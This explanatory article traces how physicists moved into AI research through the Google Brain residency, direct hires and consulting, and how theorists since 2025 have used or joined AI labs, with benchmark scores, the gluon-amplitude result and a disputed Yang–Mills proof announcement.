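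These eleven careers are among the easiest to trace. Seven of the eleven people started at Google.

| Person | Physics background | First AI post | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Schoenholz | Condensed matter, PhD at Pennsylvania | Google Brain resident, 2016 | OpenAI |
| Yasaman Bahri | Condensed matter, PhD at Berkeley | Google Brain resident, 2017 | Google DeepMind |
| Jaehoon Lee | String theory, postdoc at British Columbia | Google Brain resident, 2017 | Anthropic |
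| Atish Agarwala | Theory of evolution, physics PhD at Stanford | Google AI resident, 2019 | Google DeepMind |
| Guy Gur-Ari | String theory and black holes, postdoc | Google, about 2018 | Augment Code, chief scientist |
| Ethan Dyer | High-energy theory | Google | Google (2022) |
| Dan Roberts | Black holes, postdoc in Princeton | Facebook AI Research, by 2019 | OpenAI, leads a team called Frontiers |
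| Sho Yaida | Black holes, then glasses, postdoc at Duke | Facebook AI Research, by 2019 | Facebook AI Research |
| Adam Brown | Cosmology and black holes, Stanford | Google, 2018 | Google DeepMind, leads Blueshift |
| Jared Kaplan | High-energy theory, professor at Johns Hopkins | OpenAI consultant, about 2019 | Anthropic, chief science officer |
| Sam McCandlish | Quantum gravity, PhD at Stanford | OpenAI, 2018 | Anthropic, chief architect |

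People who tried AI and gave up are much harder to find, so the table can't show how often each route worked.

### The Google Brain residency

Google Brain was a large research team working on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In October 2015 it announced a 12-month residency for people who wanted to learn this kind of research. *Google Brain Residency Program* (Dean and Phillips, 2017) describes the first group, which arrived in June 2016. Some were new graduates, with degrees from bachelor's to PhD in subjects including physics, biology and neuroscience. Others had worked in industry for years.

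The first class of the Google Brain Residency had 27 people (Google, 2018), and another 35 started in July 2017 (Metz and Liu, 2017, *The Google Brain Residency Program*). By late 2019 the program had been renamed the Google AI Residency and had nearly 100 residents in nine locations (Meckley, 2019, *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program*). None of these accounts includes the number of residents who were physicists.

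In its advice to applicants, Google asked for a degree in a technical subject such as computer science, mathematics or statistics, or equivalent experience. It encouraged people with unusual backgrounds to apply, and said it was looking above all for motivation to learn and a strong interest in deep learning. Theorists who had no postdoc offer by January 7, the usual deadline for accepting one in high-energy theory, could still apply for the 2017 class, because applications closed on January 13.

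Colin Raffel, who was in the residency's first cohort and already had a PhD in machine learning applied to music, describes the training in *my year at brain*. He compares the residency to a year of a PhD without classes. He usually read papers for an hour or two in the morning and spent the rest of the day writing code for experiments. Several members of the team advised him, and if he had a question about a recent paper, there was a good chance that one of its authors sat nearby.

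Raffel also had far more computing power at Google. As a student he had spent a lot of time getting the most out of a single graphics chip, the kind of processor that trains most neural networks. Now he could run an experiment on dozens or even hundreds of them without anyone minding. Residents could also mostly choose their own topics. Raffel recalls a fellow resident called Sam, presumably Schoenholz, pointing out that he had just written a chemistry paper and asking which other machine-learning lab would have let him.

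Schoenholz had studied glasses, solids whose atoms are arranged almost as randomly as those of a liquid. His first project at Google used theory to predict which settings would let a deep network learn, instead of a long search by trial and error. One of his coauthors was Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor who had written his PhD thesis on string theory.

Schoenholz already had experience with machine learning, however. The University of Pennsylvania's listing for him, *Schoenholz, Samuel*, includes a 2015 paper that used it to identify which particles in a glass were likely to move. The solid-state physicist Ekin Dogus Cubuk co-wrote the paper. Cubuk got his PhD from Harvard in 2016, and he too took the one-year residency. Google hired him in 2018, and he eventually led a group of 22 people, Physics Today reports.

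Bahri and Lee both moved into machine learning in 2017. Bahri had just finished a PhD in condensed-matter theory at Berkeley, on topics such as quantum systems that never settle into thermal equilibrium. Lee had finished his PhD at MIT in 2015 and spent two years as a postdoc at the University of British Columbia, according to Google's *Jaehoon Lee*. They worked together on their first project, showing with Schoenholz and others that a very wide network with random parameters behaves like a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that can be analyzed with pen and paper.

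The residency accepted people with little experience, but the theorists who did well in it had often already started on machine learning by themselves. Bahri gave a talk at Google's machine-learning seminar in New York in August 2016, a year before joining. Lee mentions organizing a deep-learning study group in Vancouver, probably while he was a postdoc there.

Bahri stayed with Google and, according to Bahri's own page, now combines machine learning with condensed matter and materials. Lee spent seven years there, most recently on the Gemini models, and joined Anthropic in June 2024. Schoenholz worked at OpenAI, then joined the founding team of Thinking Machines Lab, a company started by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. He went back to OpenAI in January 2026 (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*), and Barret Zoph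 and Luke Metz returned with him. All three had been in the first residency class of 27 almost ten years earlier.

The residency also took people from astronomy. Joseph Antognini had studied the motions of small groups of bodies under gravity, such as three stars orbiting one another. As a resident, he worked with Lee and others to study how much faster a network learns when it processes more examples at a time. He later became an engineer at Whisper, a company that used deep learning to improve hearing aids.

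Agarwala did his Stanford physics PhD on mathematical models of evolution. He entered the residency in 2019 and stayed on as a research scientist.

Many of the first residents did the same, according to Metz and Liu, while others went on to PhD programs in machine learning at universities such as Stanford and Oxford. A PhD program was a sensible next step for a 22-year-old, but a 30-year-old theorist who already had a doctorate was presumably counting on a job at the end of the year.

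### Postdocs who went straight to a company

Gur-Ari and his friends skipped the training year. In Modern CTO's *Revolutionizing AI as a Physicist with Guy Gur-Ari, Co-Founder at Augment*, he says that he heard a lot of talk about machine learning as a string theory postdoc at Stanford, and that he and some friends started looking into it. He already knew how to program. He says his first research ideas were very bad but improved over time.

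He and a few colleagues from physics then proposed a new team to Google. Physicists, engineers and computer scientists would study how neural networks work inside, using methods from theoretical physics to simplify the calculations. Google agreed, and the team, led by Gur-Ari, grew from three members to about ten. He doesn't say when it started, but it was probably around 2018, because he says GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, came out about two years later.

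Gur-Ari was also at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which he doesn't mention in the interview. The institute's *Guy Gur-Ari* dates his PhD from the Weizmann Institute in Israel to 2014, and the research it describes suggests that he went to Princeton after Stanford, which would make Princeton his last physics post. For the first two years, his team at Google mostly studied image-recognition networks and how to train them more efficiently. He later cofounded Augment Code, which makes AI tools for programmers at large companies, and is its chief scientist, according to WeAreDevelopers' *Guy Gur-Ari*.

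Dyer, another high-energy theorist, took a similar path to Google. In December 2018 he, Gur-Ari and Roberts posted *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, a paper about the directions in which a network's parameters move during training. By 2022 Dyer and Gur-Ari were working on Minerva, a language model for mathematics and science problems. Google's page *Ethan S Dyer* lists Minerva.

Roberts took a less direct path. According to his website, danintheory, he did a PhD at MIT and a postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study, then became a research scientist at Facebook's AI laboratory in New York. But in 2012, well before he left physics, he had also cofounded Diffeo, which built software to help people gather information, and he was its chief technology officer. Salesforce bought Diffeo in 2019, and Roberts worked there as a researcher before joining Sequoia Capital.

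He writes on his website that he tried to start another AI company while at Sequoia and failed, an admission that is unusual in this kind of career history. According to Sequoia Capital, he then joined OpenAI in 2024 and soon became a core contributor to o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. He still has a visiting position in theoretical physics at MIT.

Facebook also hired Yaida, who later wrote a textbook on deep learning theory with Roberts. Facebook AI's *Sho Yaida* describes a PhD on black holes at Stanford, followed by postdocs on glasses at MIT and Duke. In his early work at Facebook, he adapted an idea from statistical mechanics, that the size of a system's fluctuations in equilibrium is related to how quickly it loses energy. He looked for similar relations in the random jitter of a network's parameters during training.

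Brown joined Google in 2018. He had previously worked on the Big Bang, inflation (the very rapid expansion thought to have followed it), the long-term fate of the universe and black holes, according to the Aspen Center for Physics' *Meet Our Physicists*. He had held posts at Princeton and Stanford, where he taught general relativity. His team at Google, Blueshift, works on the scientific and reasoning abilities of AI models, and he was a core contributor to Gemini.

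Some postdocs took jobs working on commercial products. Nikhil Anand finished a PhD under Kaplan at Johns Hopkins in 2018 and went to McGill University as a high-energy theory postdoc. He then joined Amazon, where he worked on the speech and language models behind Alexa. He is now back in academia as a machine-learning researcher at Harvard's Kempner Institute.

### Kaplan's part-time start

Kaplan had the most to lose of anyone in the table, because he already had a permanent job. His Harvard thesis was about holography, the idea that a theory with gravity can be equivalent to one without it in fewer dimensions. His physics career was going well. By 2018 he had been a professor for about six years, and Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan* lists a 2015 CAREER award, which the National Science Foundation gives to promising young faculty.

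周 reports that Kaplan began spending part of his time on machine learning in early 2018. An automatically generated profile on Lessie says he was a research consultant at OpenAI from January 2019 to December 2020, but his first papers suggest the collaboration began a little earlier. In December 2018 he, McCandlish and Amodei posted *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, which they wrote with a team at OpenAI. The paper offered a way to predict how many examples a network can usefully process at once, and it seems to have been the first AI project for both Kaplan and McCandlish.

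Consulting let Kaplan try machine learning without leaving physics. He worked on the scaling laws, which he and his colleagues published in January 2020, and then on GPT-3 and Codex, a model that writes computer code. About a year after the scaling laws were published, he cofounded Anthropic. The Hertz Foundation still describes him as an associate professor at Johns Hopkins, so even moving fully into AI didn't require him to resign at once.

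A postdoc could hardly have done this, but professors can usually decide how to spend their research time, and those with tenure don't have to apply for another job in a year. Part-time work at a company doesn't always lead to a full move, though. Ganguli, who coauthored Schoenholz's first paper at Google, also became a research scientist at Facebook in 2020, the year he got tenure, and he kept his laboratory at Stanford.

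In 2021 Bahri, Lee, Dyer, Kaplan and Utkarsh Sharma wrote a paper that tried to explain why scaling laws exist. Four of them had come by three of these routes: Bahri and Lee through the residency, Dyer by joining Google directly, and Kaplan by starting as a consultant.

### The friends who founded Anthropic

The physicists at Anthropic were connected largely through Dario Amodei, who began a physics PhD at Princeton. 周 describes how a conversation with the neuroscientist Michael Berry in 2007 led Amodei to biophysics. He built a device to record the electrical signals of many nerve cells at once. As a postdoc at Stanford's medical school, he looked for signs of cancer in proteins, as the Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei* also describes.

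Amodei moved into AI before anyone in the table. At the end of 2014 he joined the Chinese company Baidu, where his first project was a speech recognition system called Deep Speech 2. He went to Google Brain less than a year later, and to OpenAI in 2016.

In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation that Anthropic recorded among its founders, Amodei says he never explicitly pitched AI to Kaplan. He kept showing him results from AI models and pointing out how general they were, until Kaplan agreed. Kaplan jokes that he wanted to spend more time with his friends. He also thinks he helped recruit McCandlish, who joined OpenAI in 2018. Kaplan apparently had no formal role there yet, so he must have helped as a friend rather than as a manager.

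Some of these friendships were much older than the company. Chris Olah, another founder, met Amodei and Kaplan when he was 19 and they were postdocs. He later sat next to Amodei at Google Brain and worked with the others at OpenAI. Amodei and Kaplan had both been undergraduates at Stanford and had fellowships from the Hertz Foundation, which pays for PhDs in science and engineering. Roberts had one too, and the foundation has published an account of how it helped his company.

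At OpenAI the group worked on GPT-2, the scaling laws and GPT-3. They studied scaling within a safety team that Amodei had started, partly because they thought people would take safety more seriously if someone could forecast how AI would improve. Hertz Foundation's *Balancing AI Innovation and Safety* says that all seven Anthropic founders left over concerns about safety and OpenAI's direction. They started Anthropic in early 2021.

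In the conversation, one founder from physics, evidently Kaplan, recalls that AI researchers seemed almost afraid of ambitious ideas after years of disappointment in their field. Another replies that physicists are very arrogant and are always proposing grand schemes. This was partly a joke, but it may have helped that outsiders didn't know which ideas the field considered foolish.

A friend inside a company could also tell a physicist things that weren't in job advertisements. Kaplan saw results before deciding, and Cubuk had his friend at Google. Location probably mattered for the same reason, since a theorist in a town with no AI companies had fewer chances to hear such things. At least six of the eleven people in the table had studied or worked at Stanford, a short drive from Google and less than an hour from OpenAI.

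### What made entry possible

Physicists could enter the field without another degree, and some taught themselves instead of doing a residency. Jiang Xu, whose interest in deep learning began with AlphaGo, told 周 that he learned Python, took Andrew Ng's online course and contributed to open-source projects. That was enough to get him an AI job in Silicon Valley, and he joined OpenAI a year later. He has since founded a robotics company in China.

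Misha Laskin took a more academic path. After his first start-up, he did a postdoc in AI at Berkeley, which was a familiar kind of job for a physicist and came with an advisor. He then joined DeepMind and worked on Gemini. In 2024 he cofounded Reflection AI, which aims to build an open alternative to the leading labs' models.

The software for building neural networks was free. Google released its own, TensorFlow, in November 2015, a month after it announced the residency. TensorFlow and similar programs calculate the slope of the loss automatically, so a physicist could write down a new network without doing the calculus by hand. Most of the important research was also free to read. One of Anthropic's founders started reading AI papers at work when he was a journalist, and printed out more to read at home. Raffel wrote in 2017 that publishing and sharing results was as much a part of his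 job at Google as it would have been at a university.

A beginner didn't need many chips either, because the questions that interested physicists, such as why deep networks are hard to train, came up in small networks as well as large ones. Gur-Ari's team could spend two years on image recognition and still be working on a central problem in the field. A theorist could do useful experiments on a university computer and then show the results to a company.

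### What has become harder since

Computing has changed the most. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, its training took

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations

By 2020, a chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would have needed about 100 years to train one of the largest models, so someone who wanted to study how these models learned had to work at a company that was training one.

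Even well-funded companies can now find it difficult to get enough chips. Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in July 2025, yet Kahn and Goldman list access to chips among the likely reasons Schoenholz and others left six months later. The established labs had built their own data centers and got priority from Nvidia, the main supplier. But a former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money, so access to chips may have been a minor reason.

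Large language models made some experiments cheaper. Gur-Ari says his team could study how GPT-3 solved problems by giving it tasks, without training anything. Outsiders can also adapt models that others have trained, and Thinking Machines' first product, Tinker, helps researchers do this. A physicist with little money can therefore still start by studying how models behave, but would struggle to test a new way of training the biggest ones.

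Published papers have become a poorer guide to the leading labs' work. Yao wrote in 2025 that the labs no longer published their core research, a very different picture from Raffel's description of Google in 2017. Outsiders can still learn the basics from public papers, but they may work for months on a problem that a lab has already solved privately. Personal contacts are probably more useful as a result.

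Researchers may also have less freedom to choose their topics. When Schoenholz was a resident, Google didn't expect its researchers to help with products. When he returned to OpenAI in 2026, he was due to work under Zoph, who reported to the head of applications rather than the head of research. Kahn and Goldman think this may show that the three wanted to build products, so the arrangement could have been their choice.

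Formal requirements have changed less. Meta says that for its residency in 2021 and 2022, it treated machine learning experience as an advantage but also recruited people from physics, finance and linguistics. OpenAI's 2026 residency, which hires residents as full-time employees, is still open to physicists and to self-taught engineers who learn quickly and have original ideas. Anthropic also still hires many people without machine learning experience.

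Other openings are narrower. The *2025 PhD Residency* at X, the research laboratory owned by Google's parent company, is for students currently enrolled in a technical PhD program, which would exclude a postdoc like Lee, who had finished his doctorate two years before he joined Google. It also asks residents to build and test AI agents for a particular project, whereas the Brain residents could mostly follow their own interests. Few of the theorists in the table could have met the requirement of five years' software experience for Anthropic's interpretability job in 2026.

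In 2016, a physicist applying to Google Brain could point to few physicists who had succeeded in AI. So many have succeeded since then that a physics background may now be an advantage with some employers. 周 reports that in 2026 the founder of a Chinese internet company asked specifically to interview physicists for AI jobs.

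## Why have senior theorists joined AI companies since 2023?

Most of the known moves by physics professors began in October 2025 or later, when AI models had started to do the calculations that theorists do. Many of these professors seem to have joined to use AI on physics rather than to study AI, and most kept their university posts. The new motives were that some theorists expected AI to overtake them and that the companies had models and computing power nobody outside could use.

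### Fifty unpublished problems

Suvrat Raju helped to build the clearest measure of what AI can do in theoretical physics. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for the hardest problems they could supply in their own areas, with unpublished answers that were easy to check and hard to guess. Some contributors used unpublished results from their notes, but more often they changed a problem from one of their recent papers so that the old answer no longer applied. The 50 problems range from fluid flow to quantum gravity, and probably no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them.

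One problem is to calculate the "Page time" of a model black hole, roughly when information starts to come back out. The solver has to find a paper on the five-dimensional version, rework its equations for four dimensions, and write a program that can solve them without failing at the points where terms become infinite. Raju, who had co-written that paper, needed about a day. Before AI agents existed, the few other people able to do it would have needed several days.

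An agent is a language model with tools. In this test, the agents could run programs and, in one version, search the web. Each agent got one prompt, no hints and, for most problems, up to eight hours.

| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without | Cost per problem with web search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
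| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | about $1.80 |

The cost for GLM spreads the price of a subscription over both versions of the test.

Astra initially scored nearly 90%. Kagan-Kans reports that the organizers then showed the model the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra's reply was that the experts had made the mistakes. The experts checked their work, found subtle errors and corrected them, and each time Astra's answer was right. The one problem it missed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No agent solved it, and the solution depends partly on wordplay.

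Andreas Karch, a theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had supplied one of the wrong solutions. He now has Astra check one of his old papers for mistakes each day, and he says it returns comments on nearly all of them.

Each agent took the test only once, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate of about 90%. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their own problems, so a few answers could have leaked. The larger limitation is that the test used what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist extends a known result with known methods. Supervisors often give such problems to new PhD students, and some researchers make whole papers out of them.

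Agents do much worse when they have to carry out a whole project. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) set them 56 tasks that 42 physicists had based on their own research, including computational and experimental work. The agents had to review the literature, plan and do the research, and write a paper. The best setup passed 46 of 168 attempts, or 27%. Agents rarely failed for lack of physics knowledge. More often their reasoning wasn't rigorous enough, or they lacked an expert's intuition.

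Raju's group had a similar impression. In their experience, agents are bad at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting, and when asked to suggest new problems, they dwell on details that people find dull. In October 2026 the group wrote that autonomous agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, although they had solved famous problems in mathematics.

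### The gluon formula

In early 2026 AI helped with a more original piece of work, *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026), which studied collisions of gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Theorists calculate the probability of each outcome of a collision from a quantity called the amplitude. A gluon has plus or minus helicity depending on whether it spins along or against its direction of motion. A famous one-line formula gives the amplitude when exactly two gluons have minus helicity. Physicists often presumed that the amplitude was zero when only one did, at least in the leading approximation.

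The usual argument that the amplitude is zero relies on counting. Each of the *n* gluons contributes a polarization vector, which must pair with another polarization vector or with a momentum. Theorists can choose their description so that no two polarization vectors pair with each other. All *n* must then pair with momenta, but the calculation contains at most *n* − 2 of these, so the amplitude must be zero.

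This choice becomes impossible in "half-collinear" arrangements, where half of the numbers describing each gluon's momentum line up for all the gluons. The argument then fails, so the amplitude can be nonzero. No collider could produce such an arrangement, because it needs complex momenta or a world with two dimensions of time. Theorists often work in such settings because the settings can reveal structure that is hard to see in ordinary space.

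With four gluons, the main part of the amplitude is

*A*₁₂₃₄ = ½ (*s*₂₃ *s*₄₁ + *s*₁₂ *s*₃₄)

where each *s* is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of two of the gluons. The formula for five gluons has 8 terms and the one for six has 32. Alfredo Guevara, at the Institute for Advanced Study, had worked out a very complicated general expression, but the group couldn't simplify it. An earlier version of ChatGPT had "just fumbled" when they tried it in spring 2025, the Harvard theorist Andrew Strominger says in Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026).

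GPT-5.2 Pro, which anyone could pay to use, did better. It conjectured a formula for any *n* in the special case where one minus gluon decays into *n* − 1 plus gluons. The formula is a single product of *n* − 2 simple factors and always gives +1, −1 or 0. An unreleased OpenAI model then proved the formula in a 12-hour run. The physicists spent about a week checking the result by hand and writing the paper. In March 2026 a follow-up, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

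Alex Lupsasca, who had joined OpenAI the previous fall, called the formula "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics that is done by an AI". His claim is compatible with what Raju's group wrote about breakthroughs, because this AI was not autonomous. People chose the problem, worked out the first cases and knew what a good answer would look like. Strominger had picked the problem because he could state it clearly, and he said the team might have found the trick the next day or never. Lupsasca and a coauthor, OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil, had an interest in making the result sound important, but other physicists can check the formula without trusting OpenAI.

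### The expectation that AI will overtake theorists

In early 2025 Lupsasca thought ChatGPT was useful mainly for proofreading grant proposals. When he got stuck on an equation for the magnetic fields around pulsars, a friend suggested a paid version of the model. It solved the equation in 11 minutes using an identity from an obscure Norwegian journal of the 1950s, though it made a slip writing out the answer. In June he published a calculation of new black hole symmetries that he thought only a handful of people in the world could have done. He says in Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics* (2026) that when GPT-5 came out, it reproduced one of his best papers in 30 minutes. He then contacted OpenAI because he wanted to be part of what he saw as the biggest change to theoretical physics in his lifetime.

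Jared Kaplan made the boldest forecast. In early 2026 he said that in about three years AI could be writing papers as good as those of Edward Witten or Nima Arkani-Hamed, his PhD supervisor, and that it could replace theoretical physicists. The forecast can't explain Kaplan's own move, because he had left physics years earlier, and he has a commercial interest in it because his company sells AI. But other physicists with no AI to sell had reached similar conclusions.

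Mike, the physicist who studied neural networks at the Institute for Advanced Study, had started to worry in 2023. Getting from GPT-3 to ChatGPT had taken more than two years, and he tried to guess how long it would take to get from ChatGPT to an AI that could match Einstein. He could see arguments for three years and for 30, but none that would leave him time for a full career. In December 2025 he decided to leave the institute, one of the most desirable places in the field, where he could have lunch every day with the eminent string theorist Juan Maldacena. But Mike was not a professor, and he went to a safety nonprofit, so his story is only indirect evidence of why senior theorists joined companies.

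Xi Yin, a string theorist at Harvard, told the Harvard Crimson in April 2026 that he didn't believe humans had any intellectual ability that AI could not reproduce, according to 量子位's *中科大少年班天才离职OpenAI，哈佛史上最年轻华人正教授，只待了5个月* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. He estimated that AI had made the programming in his research at least 100 times faster, even though it needed close supervision. In a few weeks it wrote code that would have taken him ten years.

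Yin also said he would be happy for AI to find the answers as long as somebody could verify them, and that thinking of them himself mattered less. David Hogg takes the opposite view, that astrophysicists want to do astrophysics rather than learn the answers. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics warned that AI companies were producing answers faster than people could understand them, and Yin endorsed a rebuttal. He seems to have joined OpenAI with little regret about what AI might do to his profession.

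When people asked Strominger whether AI would make him obsolete, he answered, "Call it vanity. I think I'm irreplaceable." He thinks AI will let physicists do more, but that they will have to learn to use it, as good scientists have always had to learn new tools. That belief could also be a strong reason to spend a year at an AI company.

### Von Hippel's reply

Matt von Hippel, a former particle theorist who writes the blog 4 gravitons, replied to Kaplan in early 2026. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that AI would soon write papers as appealing to physicists as Witten's. He didn't think this would put theorists out of work, because universities don't try to get the most research for their money. They have separate budgets for people and equipment, ask their current researchers whom to hire, and want people who win grants, which an AI can't apply for.

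Von Hippel considered three other ways AI might take over physics. Governments that want to cut physics could use AI as an excuse, but they could do that now, however good the models are. Physicists could also let AI do most of their work. He thought this was more plausible, but expected some subfields to change faster than others, depending on what hiring committees and funders reward. Some subfields might ban AI-written papers. Rich outsiders could also pay for so much research by AI that physicists would have nothing left they wanted to do. Von Hippel has written for one such person, whose foundation is trying to build an "AI physicist". He expects these funders to choose topics they have heard of, which would also make the change uneven across subfields.

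Von Hippel suspects that Kaplan's training gave him a distorted picture. To a student of someone as brilliant and charismatic as Arkani-Hamed, it may look as though universities simply hire the best people to do the best research. Von Hippel thinks it isn't obvious what the best research is.

This is a good answer to the claim that theorists will soon lose their jobs. It is less helpful to someone like Mike, who worried about losing the activity that gave his life meaning. A university could keep paying him for decades after an AI began doing the interesting part of his work. The argument about jobs also matters least to the most recent movers, since tenured professors would be among the last to be dismissed. If fear for their jobs were the main reason for moving, we would expect postdocs to leave first.

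Von Hippel's argument may also underestimate the effect on students' training. Chandra and colleagues say that supervisors can no longer give beginners some of the paper's test problems as original research, because an AI agent can solve them for a few dollars. Even if universities keep all their professors, they could find it harder to train new theorists.

The technology has improved quickly. Later in 2026 von Hippel challenged AI companies to complete one of the big unfinished calculations in his old field, such as the ninth order of quantum corrections in a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force. Researchers at Anthropic gave the problem to Claude, which solved it with known methods for one or two thousand dollars. Lance Dixon, an expert on these calculations, had ways to validate the answer. Von Hippel wrote about the result for Anthropic's website in September.

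### Models that outsiders can't use

Theorists don't need to join a company to use AI. Witten has credited Claude Opus in recent papers. Maldacena told Kagan-Kans that he uses AI for literature searches and some calculations, and that colleagues find it helpful for calculations that used to be too long. Karch runs agents around the clock on a free subscription from OpenAI. In October a Turkish physicist reported that Claude had reproduced the core of his PhD thesis in 10 hours. The original had taken him a year and 500 pages of handwritten calculations.

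Companies can also give theorists access to models that aren't for sale yet. Strominger had told Lupsasca that physics needed him more than Silicon Valley did. In January 2026 Lupsasca invited Strominger to OpenAI to try its in-house model on a hard problem, and Strominger chose one about gluons. Lupsasca expected the model to fail and hoped OpenAI could learn from its mistakes. Strominger said afterward that for a moment it had felt like working with a creative person. By October he was a visiting scientist at OpenAI.

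Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, was already enthusiastic about AI in March 2026. The abstract of *Reasoning AIccelerators for High Energy Physics* (Craig, 2026) starts from the idea that new data often drive breakthroughs in particle physics. Accelerators have traditionally supplied the data, and Craig hoped that AI models could generate "theoretical data" as well as interpret experimental results. This idea is attractive because the field may wait decades for its next big collider.

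In October, during a one-year visiting position at OpenAI, Craig posted a 123-page paper on how to define particles such as electrons and quarks on a grid of points when a force treats their left- and right-handed versions differently. He apparently hadn't worked on grid methods before. Craig proposed the strategy, and GPT-6 Astra did much of the rigorous mathematics. Peter Woit, usually a harsh critic of OpenAI, found it very interesting that a physicist could use AI to make up for expertise he lacked, but thought the result was a modest advance on an approach others had abandoned for good reasons.

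An inside position helps more the longer unreleased models stay ahead of public ones. The model that proved the gluon formula was probably no longer ahead by September, when OpenAI published its safety report on Astra. A lead of several months is still valuable in physics, because the first person to publish a result gets the credit. Visitors may also get far more computing power than a university could pay for, and help from people who know the models well.

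These advantages could make theoretical physics less equal. Theory has always been cheap compared with experiment, so a good theorist in a poor department could compete with one at Harvard. Chandra and colleagues expect harder problems to need more computing and worry about who will afford it. Their own problems cost only a few dollars each, so for routine calculations AI may have made the field more equal for now.

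### The moves and their terms

Seven of the known cases are at OpenAI.

| Person | Field | University | Position at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Roberts | Black holes, deep learning theory | MIT (visiting) | Employee since 2024 |
| Alex Lupsasca | Black holes | Vanderbilt | Research scientist since October 2025 |
| Nathaniel Craig | Particle theory | UC Santa Barbara | Visiting scientist, one year |
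| Xiao-Liang Qi | Condensed matter, quantum gravity | Stanford | Visiting scientist |
| Eva Silverstein | String theory, cosmology | Stanford | Visiting scientist |
| Andrew Strominger | String theory, black holes | Harvard | Visiting scientist |
| Xi Yin | String theory | Harvard | Visiting scientist, June to November 2026 |

The list is incomplete. It includes only people connected with OpenAI's physics work, and leaves out others such as Maissam Barkeshli, a condensed-matter theorist who joined Anthropic. It also leaves out younger theorists such as Yao, who went to Anthropic from a postdoc.

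Lupsasca was the first person to join OpenAI for Science, a team that Weil set up to make the company's models better at research. Axios' *OpenAI hires black hole physicist in broader science push* (2025) reported that he would continue as a professor at Vanderbilt, while the Harvard Gazette says he took leave. Both may be partly right, since professors on leave usually keep their posts. The gluon paper lists him at both OpenAI and Vanderbilt.

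Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported in April that Weil, the team's leader, was leaving during a reorganization, two months after the gluon paper. OpenAI continued to recruit physicists, but Weil's departure shows that a professor's project at a company may depend on an executive who could be gone within a year.

### The Santa Barbara workshop

Roberts and the five visiting scientists organized a week-long workshop in October 2026 at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP), a research center in Santa Barbara that hosts visiting physicists. KITP's *Intermediate-Scale AI for Physics* page lists all six as coordinators and gives the aim as "constructive dialogue" among theoretical physicists and between them and the frontier labs. The page doesn't mention that the coordinators worked with OpenAI.

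The workshop's page does not mention the OpenAI connection, but Craig did in his opening remarks, which KITP recorded. According to Woit, Craig said that Roberts was an OpenAI employee and the other five were visiting scientists, but that "this is not an OpenAI program".

Woit also objected that KITP had recorded only part of the program. The two group sessions called "panels" are on video, but the six called "discussions", including those about relations between theorists and the labs, are not. Craig said KITP's policy was not to record discussions. Woit checked the schedules of the previous ten KITP conferences and found several discussion sessions, all on video. This suggests that the organizers wanted unusual privacy, but people also speak more frankly without a camera.

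Woit later heard that some sessions were marked "academics only" because many participants apparently feared that if people connected with the labs heard their ideas, the labs would use better models and more computing to develop them first. If this secondhand account is true, some of the secrecy protected academics from the companies, and professors who worked for both may have been in an awkward position.

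### The Yang–Mills proof

On Monday, October 26, three days after the workshop ended, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind the strong and weak forces. Physicists had used the theory for half a century without a rigorous proof that it makes sense in four dimensions. The models had produced the proof on September 9, and OpenAI said it had waited until a computer had checked it. Woit presumed that the workshop's organizers knew about the result and kept quiet so that the company could announce it with more publicity, but he offered no direct evidence that they knew.

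OpenAI gave the 1,147-page written proof only to a small group led by the Nobel laureate David Gross. The group said it was keeping the document private because it might contain errors. After checking that the computer version proved the right statement, the group released that version in November with an assessment. It kept the written proof private while it worked to understand and explain it. Its members promised not to claim credit for AI's discoveries, but said they should be recognized for the understanding they developed.

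Woit thought this gave the group an unfair head start, since it could study the document while everyone else waited. He also thought the secrecy had become pointless, because within hours of the release others were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the proof. The mathematicians who advise OpenAI on releasing results had called for the details to be published immediately, and a large group of prominent theorists later issued a statement against withholding such results.

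Woit also objected that OpenAI had linked its proof to a famous prize problem, which asks mathematicians to show that the theory exists and that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. According to Woit, the official description of the problem excludes this type of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties, which OpenAI had not done. Gross's group agreed that the question of the particle's mass was still open. OpenAI also said it had proved that a "completion of the Standard Model" exists but released no details, and Woit suspected that it was a theory that experiments had ruled out long ago.

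Since then, some US theorists have tried to arrange access for people outside the companies. A pilot project called the Alignment Institute for Fundamental Science says it is building a platform for researchers and will eventually offer "broad access to AI resources". Woit heard that it grew out of the Santa Barbara workshop and was negotiating preferred access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The project had not named its members when he wrote about it, but he reported that they were all in the United States. If it opens as planned, theorists could use the best models without working for a lab, though until then it may only create another group of insiders.

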